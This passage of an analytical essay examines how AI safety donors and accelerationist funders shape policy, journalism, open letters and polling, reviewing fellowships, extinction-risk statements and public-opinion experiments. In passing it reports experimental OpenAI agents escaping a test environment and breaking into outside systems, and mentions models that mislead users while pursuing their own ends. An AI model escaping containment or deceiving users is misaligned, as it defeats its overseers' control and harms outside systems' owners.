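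| Donors' money changed the details | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible for staffing only |
| There would have been no such policy without donors | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

In all three cases, a government that already wanted to act turned to people who had been preparing for years. Biden and Sullivan wanted to compete with China, Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI, and the advisers gave them something specific to do. The advisers had much less success when the politicians changed their minds, as with the reporting rule. The British institute, which has lasted best, had its own staff and public budget from the start.

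No public record shows Open Philanthropy telling CSET or RAND what to recommend. But on its 2019 grant page, Open Philanthropy explained which views and background made Matheny attractive to fund, and said it would need to reconsider its support if he left. A director who read that might well have felt some pressure to keep the funder's approval. Yet Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million within months of Matheny leaving for the White House, so it doesn't seem to have used its money to keep him there.

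The Examiner, which is critical of these donors, similarly says that Matheny's and Buchanan's ties to CSET don't prove that anyone dictated their opinions, and that donors often back people who already agree with them. Coefficient Giving now describes its role in much the same way. In its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney wrote that philanthropy should help to keep carefully checked policy ideas ready for use and put "thoughtful people in the room". This raises the question of who decides which people count as thoughtful.

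Before the first grant, Matheny had been a senior intelligence official, and Buchanan was already teaching at Georgetown and had published a well-timed book on cybersecurity. Either could probably have got a job in the Biden White House without CSET, but they would have arrived with fewer colleagues who had spent two years working out how to restrict China's chip supply.

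## Grants for journalism, video and public statements

Donors have tried to reach people beyond the few dozen officials advisers can talk to by paying for reporters' salaries, news desks, online videos and the organisations behind open letters. The journalism grants have probably led to more reporters covering AI than newsrooms would have hired on their own. Critics have shown who funds the journalism, but they have not identified a story that a funder ordered.

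### The Tarbell fellowship

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, pays reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms. According to its *Fellowship* page, applicants take a work test and interview with Tarbell, then interview with newsrooms. Fellows spend about three months studying AI and journalism, mostly online, followed by nine months as full-time reporters. Tarbell pays them $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. TIME, Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News have hosted fellows. The class grew from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

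Nearly all of Tarbell's grant money comes from AI safety donors. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26.0 million in grants to the center since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million of this (89%), and Tallinn gave $2.1 million. Tarbell depends more on a single donor than the AI safety field as a whole does.

Tarbell's main safeguard is a "firewall" between its funders and the fellows' work. Crosson told Semafor that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" (Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and the Verge's parent company said fellows answer to the outlets' own editors. Coefficient Giving said it is not involved in coverage decisions. Tarbell also refuses anonymous donations above $10,000 and asks host newsrooms to disclose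 its support.

The best-known case is a Tarbell fellow's story, published by NBC in autumn 2025, about legal threats that OpenAI had made against non-profits critical of the company. One of those non-profits, the Future of Life Institute, also funds Tarbell. NBC added a note about the connection only after OpenAI complained privately about who had paid the reporter.

OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the funding, but the funder it singled out was a minor one. The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) lists a grant of $150,000, about 0.6% of Tarbell's total funding. The institute gave that money for a separate programme of grants to established journalists, so it probably paid none of the fellow's salary. A note about Coefficient Giving would have been more useful to readers.

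### What the fellows write

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows. AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, and the Examiner concluded that the donors were paying to amplify their own concerns.

Most of the Examiner's examples don't fit that conclusion very well. They include chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigoted models and data centres' energy use. Most of these are harms that AI already causes, and AI ethics researchers complain that safety donors neglect them. Only one example, models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is a typical worry of people who fear extinction. The fellowship may still have made coverage more negative overall, but the Examiner did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters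 at the same outlets, who presumably write about deepfakes too.

The Washington Examiner has benefited from a similar arrangement. In the late 2010s the Charles Koch Institute, founded by a conservative industrialist, ran a fellowship that combined its own journalism course with a subsidised newsroom job. Columbia Journalism Review lists the Examiner among the hosts. This suggests that newsrooms with different politics find it hard to turn down subsidised reporters, though it doesn't make the Examiner's facts wrong.

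In a 2025 appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center argued that newsrooms would probably fail to cover AI urgently enough, partly because many journalists doubted that AI could transform the world within 20 years or endanger society. It wanted every major newsroom to have a team that deeply understood these dangers, and it hoped to support 10,000 stories by 2030.

Tarbell says it judges applicants on their journalism and their understanding of AI rather than their ideology, which may well be true. But Tarbell also designs three months of the fellows' training, and it regards scepticism as a gap in reporters' knowledge. The training could change what fellows consider newsworthy even if nobody at Tarbell sees their drafts.

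Some of Tarbell's supporters are also sources for its fellows. Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell after several of its journalists had contacted him for articles. He praised them for reading the research and asking critical questions, and said he did not mean that they shared his opinions. Tarbell returned the money in September 2026 because Manifund, the platform that had passed it on, had hired Caroline Ellison, a former colleague of Bankman-Fried.

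Even people who like Tarbell disagree about how much its fellowships add to what would have happened without them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review that Manifund reproduces, wondered whether people trying to do this work needed fellowships, since there was more technology reporting every day. However, NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a fellow whose salary it did not have to pay, so it probably would not have hired another AI reporter with its own money. By Tarbell's count, 42% of its full-time alumni had gone on to journalism jobs at leading outlets.

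### Money for news desks

In October 2026, Tarbell announced that it would also give at least $10 million to news organisations by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the first two grants as $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video show made in partnership with NPR and hosted by the well-known technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Recipients keep full editorial control. Roose said that Tarbell had not interfered when it previously worked with Newton's newsletter (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

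These rules are normal for non-profit news. AJI, the institute behind the political news site NOTUS, uses standard wording from the Institute for Nonprofit News. Under that wording, an outlet may accept a donation to support coverage of a particular topic, but the donor gets no right to review or influence what it publishes. A donor can still set the agenda by deciding which subjects get a reporter.

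Tarbell's priorities include AI companies' lobbying and campaign spending. Most of its money for investigating them comes from Coefficient Giving, which has a stake in the same political fights, on the opposing side. A good test of the firewall would be whether the NPR team investigates Coefficient Giving as readily as it investigates OpenAI.

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, an online publication for decision-makers that had more than 6,000 subscribers in 2025. Transformer is more open about its outlook than a general newsroom would be. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* state some core views about AI, promise debate beyond them and commit it to editorial independence from its funders.

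Coefficient Giving has also funded opinion journalism directly, giving $1 million in June 2025 to The Argument, a new centre-left outlet. The grant's stated purpose was journalism about "abundance, progress, and economic growth", which sounds closer to Marc Andreessen's techno-optimism than to Nick Bostrom's concern with existential risk. The Washington Examiner points out that The Argument has since published criticism of AI companies and a favourable review of a book predicting human extinction, but a few articles are weak evidence that the grant had another purpose.

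Other funders with different views also pay for journalism. In September 2026, OpenAI committed another $10 million to the Lenfest Institute's AI fellowships for newsrooms, half of it in credits for OpenAI's own products, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The Pulitzer Center, a journalism non-profit, gives reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate AI's present effects. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) criticises technology companies for pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives".

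A billionaire can also buy a newspaper. An owner can hire and fire editors, so he has much more power over coverage than a donor who is kept out of editorial decisions. The Pulitzer Center notes that the Washington Post, which Jeff Bezos owns, has published unsigned editorials in favour of data centres, often without clearly disclosing his interest as Amazon's largest shareholder.

### Paid videos

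Coefficient Giving has funded Kurzgesagt, a popular German channel that makes animated science videos. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, which also lists Coefficient Giving's other grants, shows that the channel received $2.6 million in 2021, $3 million in 2022 and $1.7 million in 2023. The stated purposes were production, translation and short videos rather than AI in particular, so it would be wrong to count the whole $7.3 million as spending on AI messages.

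Some safety groups pay for messages about AI more directly. The Future of Life Institute funds online creators who make videos about AI's dangers, and ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants limits on superintelligent AI, has sponsored YouTube channels. A sponsor has much more control over the wording of a message than Tarbell has over a fellow's article.

On the accelerationist side, Build American AI has tried to hire influencers. It is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums) whose contributors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals, such as $5,000 for one TikTok video, to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. According to Pixel Envy, Lorenz knew about the campaign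 because the agency SM4 had pitched it to her.

Lorenz's account is good evidence that the client directed the campaign's content. The client chose the message, and a staff member at SM4 explained that the goal was to shift public debate subtly. The account does not show how many influencers accepted or whether viewers knew who was paying. Build American AI had announced a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. At $5,000 each, that would buy 2,000 videos, but only if none of the money went to ordinary advertising.

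The same test should apply to safety groups. A sponsor who writes the script directs the message, whether it is about China or extinction, and viewers need to know who the sponsor is. Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, has accused the other side of "pushing AI doomerism", though his own group's campaign relies on frightening people about China.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

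In 2023, safety groups drew wide attention with two public statements that required little more than a website and good contacts. The Future of Life Institute published the first, an open letter, in late March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They included Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, though the institute had to remove some fake signatures early on.

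News reports often called the letter "Musk-backed" because the institute had named Musk's foundation as a major funder in a European Union register of lobbyists. That description was out of date by 2023, since Buterin's 2021 gift was many times larger than Musk's pledge, even if Musk paid it in full.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the second statement and published it on 30 May. Open Philanthropy had given the centre more than $5 million in late 2022, and FTX had given it about $6.5 million before going bankrupt. The statement's single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first. They included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. Moskovitz, whose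 money had helped fund the centre, also signed.

The company heads could sign the one-sentence statement because it didn't require them to do anything. The pause letter called for a specific, expensive action, and no leading company stopped training. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, the same month he signed the letter.

Politicians paid attention to the one-sentence statement. Within days, Rishi Sunak told reporters that the British government was looking at it carefully. In September, less than four months after the statement was published, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read it out in her annual speech to the European Parliament. This is about as clear as evidence of agenda-setting by a largely donor-funded organisation gets, though the signatures of Hinton and Altman surely did more to attract politicians' attention than the organisation's budget.

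The effect on news coverage is harder to isolate. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed 5,846 articles that widely read English-language news sites published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. After the release, coverage of AI rose tenfold. Journalists also wrote more about experts and political leaders, and associated AI more closely with danger.

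That study covers the two months after the pause letter but almost nothing after the extinction statement. Even for the letter, a before-and-after comparison would mix its effect with that of other events. GPT-4 came out in March, Hinton left Google at the start of May, and Altman testified to the Senate two weeks later. The tenfold rise also dates from ChatGPT's release, four months before the letter. Roe and Perkins (2023), who studied British headlines about AI from January to May 2023, also found prominent warnings of danger, but their sample stops at about the same point.

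Researchers could get closer to an answer by measuring the daily share of AI articles that mention extinction. A jump on 30 May that did not coincide with other news would be fairly good evidence that the statement caused it. A jump that faded within a week would suggest a much smaller effect than one that lasted through the summer.

### The slowdown letter and Jacob Coxon

A similar letter in 2026 led to accusations of a hidden campaign. On 21 July, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. A week later, about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed the letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called on the government to slow the automation of AI research.

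On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. In seven posts on X, Coxon accused Anthropic and a previous employer, OpenAI, of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the thread got 169 million views, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's well-known resignation from OpenAI. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who read the thread will have been far lower, and fewer still will have changed their minds.

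Wang (2026) alleged in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that effective altruists had used the escape, the letter and the resignation in a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. The investigation appeared in late October in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded in 1987.

Public records show that people with links to effective altruism helped to organise the letter. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave it organisational support. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Encode names the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. The letter credited both non-profits, so their involvement was not hidden.

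Other links are weak evidence. Wang notes that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley joined Longview. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. Wang treats this as a tie to effective altruism, but the institute exists to promote technological progress and would be an unlikely place to plan a slowdown.

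The larger claim, that one network planned the whole sequence, is an inference from these acquaintances. Campaigners often have a letter ready when something alarming happens, and they can use an accident without having caused it. The signatories also had views of their own. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Many signatories presumably owned shares in companies that a slowdown would hurt.

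The case against Coxon is similar. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel argued that Coxon was a long-standing "doomer" who had timed the resignation for maximum effect, with help from an organised movement. Goertzel has an interest in the dispute too, as an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI.

As evidence, Goertzel cites Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology that had reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. The next year, Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that read the foundation's filings, and Goertzel calls the exact sum "online gossip".

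If the scholarship is real, it suggests that Coxon was interested in the long-term future before joining an AI company, and that the donor selected someone who probably already agreed with it. It doesn't prove that others organised the resignation four years later. Proof would need to be more direct, such as messages planning the resignation or payments to promote the posts.

Coxon wrote that the resignation was "not a marketing stunt", and Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, citing an Axios interview, that Coxon left two months before some stock options were due to vest. Money is therefore an unlikely motive, but publicity could still be one. Coxon told TIME that the next step would be to work on explaining to the public what the coming years of AI might look like.

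The reaction inside Anthropic probably explains more of the attention than any donor does. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". Coxon had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives, so journalists would have covered Amodei's response regardless of who had paid for Coxon's studies.

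## What warnings about extinction do to public opinion

Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity don't seem to make people less worried about the harm it does now. The warnings can persuade people who hear them, but very few voters have made AI a political priority. Americans' opinion of AI has worsened since 2025, probably more because of what AI has done than because of donor-funded messages about it.

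### The distraction claim

In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper in Royal Society Open Science, quotes the editorial to dispute it. Britain's House of Lords took a view closer to Nature's. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

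Some researchers in AI ethics share this complaint, the distraction claim. Warnings about extinction could distract the public, legislators or funders, but researchers have run experiments only on the public.

### The Zurich experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

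Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third group read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

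The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 of a point on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, and the numbers in the "Effect" column below should be negative.

| Study | Rating of present harms | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
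|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small P-value means chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 would have passed the usual 5% test by chance.

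Only one of the seven effects is negative, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study repeated that measurement and found a small rise. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the repeat, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely among Americans. But the third study had no British participants, so the headlines might have had this effect in Britain.

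Even participants who had just read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and rated present harms as more likely. Participants rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the question literally, because few present harms would matter as much as a catastrophe for the whole species.

The experiments have two important limits. People answered after a single set of headlines, so the results don't show what years of such headlines would do. The published effects also seem to be measured against people who read nothing. On a real front page, a story about extinction may replace one about biased software, and critics could reasonably say this lost coverage is the distraction they mean. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes carefully says that discussion of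 long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Polls suggest that concern about present harms has held up outside the laboratory too. In March 2026, after three years of prominent warnings about extinction, 84% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. A month later, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation.

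### Legislators' time and funders' money

An experiment with headlines can't show how senators use their hearings or which grants foundations reject. In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked at policy, funding and internet searches for signs that concern about extinction had distracted from AI's current harms.

If anything, funding for groups that work on AI's present harms grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after that spring's burst of publicity about extinction, it gave the league another $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

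Grunewald also estimated how Google searches for 14 present harms, campaigners and organisations changed with searches about existential risk, after controlling for general interest in AI. Ten showed no clear effect. As searches about existential risk rose, so did searches for the league and for the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell. These estimates are reliable only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe in a year with so much AI news.

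The policy evidence is mixed. Biden's executive order covered bias, privacy and fraud as well as the most powerful models, and only one of the Senate's nine AI forums was about doomsday. At the Bletchley summit, however, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

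Grunewald called each piece of evidence weak and concluded that, so far, attention to existential risk had probably not reduced attention or money for present harms. That seems right for 2023. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of the money may reflect decisions made before the warnings. Interest in nearly everything connected with AI also grew after ChatGPT, so funding for present harms could have grown and still been smaller than it would have been without the talk of extinction. Grunewald, who disclosed being closer to the safety camp, could not rule this out.

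A better test would use transcripts of legislative hearings from 2021 to 2026. Researchers could measure the share of time members spent on each harm and check whether the share for present harms fell after May 2023, when the extinction statement appeared. They would also need to know what the extra time on extinction replaced, because time taken from tax policy would not reduce attention to AI's present harms.

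### Persuasion without mobilisation

A long, serious discussion can change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

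The attendees had chosen to go to an evening event about human extinction. They answered the second survey immediately afterward, so the rise may not have lasted even a week. Still, the result suggests that the arguments work best on people who haven't heard them before, which is encouraging for donors who want to reach the public.

Getting people to act on the danger has been harder. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. The paper is joint work by the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues are themselves worried about AI wiping out humanity, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

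They offer several psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The authors admit they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

Their evidence from Google is a little better. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out, but stayed very low, and the Bletchley summit barely affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a Californian teenager who had been talking to a chatbot. However, Google's charts show searches relative to the busiest point on the chart, so a flat line can still represent many searches. People frightened by the statement might also have searched for other terms.

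The main evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, enough to rank the messages quite precisely.

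Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth out of six.

This is good evidence that other messages appeal to people more. It is weaker evidence about whether people would act, because the method only ranks messages against each other and didn't require anyone to sign anything. Jobs may be a poor campaign theme despite their score, since people in the focus groups rarely connected their own employment with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. There were also only three messages per theme, so one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score.

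Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with jobs and children, and then to push for rules such as safety testing and independent audits that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They accept that such a campaign might achieve only an age limit on chatbots. If safety donors take the advice, they will be paying for messages about present harms. Critics will then find it harder to accuse them of distracting from those harms, but might instead accuse them of hiding their real concern.

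The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) supports the view that fear of extinction has little political effect. In its survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents expected extinction but did not name AI. So only about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, and rounding could account for the difference.

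### How wording and sponsors affect the numbers

In a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, 63% said there was at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). This includes 17% who thought it "almost certain", 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Another 22% saw very little risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

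Other pollsters got very different numbers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks later, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
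| Politico, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |

The events of September may explain some of the range, but the wording of the questions must explain much of it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could honestly tell Quinnipiac they were "somewhat concerned", tell Politico the risk was "moderate" and tell The Argument that extinction was not likely. The 63% therefore doesn't measure what share of Americans expect AI to kill them.

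People also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have unintended harmful outcomes and 51.7% agreed that it would have unintended valuable ones, so at least 21% agreed with both. When YouGov asked in 2023 about nine ways humanity might end, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause it, and 25% thought the same of an alien invasion.

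Campaign groups can use these habits to get the poll results they want. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used" dangerously in the next few years, giving nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. Only 17% said no. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards". It is hard to say no to that question, because the phrase "proper safeguards" already implies that AI would be harmful without them.

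Sponsors affect which questions a poll asks and which results are publicized, though a sponsored poll can still be accurate. The Argument has received $1 million from Coefficient Giving, yet it led with the finding that hardly anyone cares about the danger, which is not an obvious choice for an outlet trying to please an AI safety donor.

The most useful polls repeat the same question. In early April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% said they were "very" or "somewhat" concerned. The share was 43% when YouGov asked again that November, after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. It was 36% in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and 43% again when YouGov asked in June 2025.

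The two statements of 2023, probably the best-known warnings that donors have helped to pay for, thus had no lasting effect detectable in these polls, though they may have had a brief one. The pause letter came out shortly before the April survey, so the 46% may already include a rise it caused, and any jump after the extinction statement could have faded by November.

### Warnings or events?

The rival explanation is that people changed their minds because they saw what AI could do and read about what had gone wrong. The timing is its best support. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Nearly four in ten adults now say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and Semafor links the change to AI's arrival in businesses and classrooms. If the warnings of 2023 had turned people against AI, attitudes should not have improved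 over the next two years.

Much of the decline in Americans' opinion of AI also came before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In May, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). After the September warnings, 64% said so in the AP-NORC poll covered by Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the fall may not be real, but they show no sign of a surge in concern.

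The Quinnipiac University Poll likewise found little change between March and late September in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Its September respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). Safety donors put more emphasis on losing control of AI, so this result suggests that respondents had not mainly absorbed the donors' message.

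The September warnings probably raised fear of extinction, at least for a while. Politico ran its poll from 13 to 15 September, days after Coxon's posts and an essay by Dario Amodei calling for a slowdown. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk did not need grants to get news coverage, so their influence on the public is a separate matter from that of the donors.

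Forlini cites the same poll as a sign that anti-AI feeling grew after Trump officials began attacking effective altruism. The poll doesn't support this, because the attacks began at about the same time and there was no earlier Politico figure to compare it with.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. As recently as October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment made no significant difference to overall concern about AI. Neither money nor events can easily explain the split, since both groups lived through the same incidents and could read the same open letters. The most likely reason is that many people take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust, and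 President Trump has called the danger a hoax.

To separate these causes, pollsters would need to ask one question every week in the same words. They could then see whether fear of extinction jumped after a donor-funded statement or after an accident such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The samples would have to be large, because even with 2,000 people in each survey, a change of less than about three percentage points is hard to tell from chance.

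An experiment would give a clearer answer. A group that pays for videos or advertisements about AI could run them in 50 of 100 towns, chosen at random, then survey residents of all 100 after one month and again after six. The Future of Life Institute, which spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, could probably afford this, as could the groups paying influencers to promote the opposite view.

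Such an experiment would miss a slower kind of influence. Donors have supported the careers of many people who now test AI systems and explain their failures to journalists, so some of the incidents that worry the public might have gone unnoticed without that support. To find out, someone would have to trace who first documented each well-known incident and who was paying them at the time. The July escape is easy to trace because OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it themselves.

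## The accelerationist donors and their route to the White House

Safety donors have mostly paid for researchers, reporters and fairly junior advisers. The investors who wanted AI built fast gained power more directly, by backing Donald Trump in 2024. Within months, some of them and people who had worked for them were running his AI policy. By September 2026, his administration was attacking the safety donors' philosophy by name.

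### What the manifesto argues

Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* starts from economic growth, which he argues can come only from adding people, using more natural resources or improving technology. Birth rates are falling in rich countries and resources are limited, so technology is the only source of growth in the long run. Small differences in growth rates add up. An economy that grows by 3% a year for 50 years ends up about 63% larger than if it had grown by 2%.

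He also argues that most of the benefit goes to the public. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2% of the value their inventions create. At that rate, everyone else gains $49 billion for every $1 billion an innovator earns, so a rule that blocks an invention mostly hurts people who never owned a share in it. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over past American inventions, and the productivity statistics behind it don't subtract harms such as pollution.

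Andreessen's best example is nuclear power. He blames its slow spread on the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until it has been shown to be safe. In 2013, the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had already prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. More reactors would have prevented more deaths. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because they get no blame for the people who die from coal smoke after they refuse a reactor. Andreessen applies the same reasoning to AI, and calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

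Four months earlier, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk. This argument can persuade even people who fear AI, because if America stops and China doesn't, an authoritarian government will build the dangerous systems instead.

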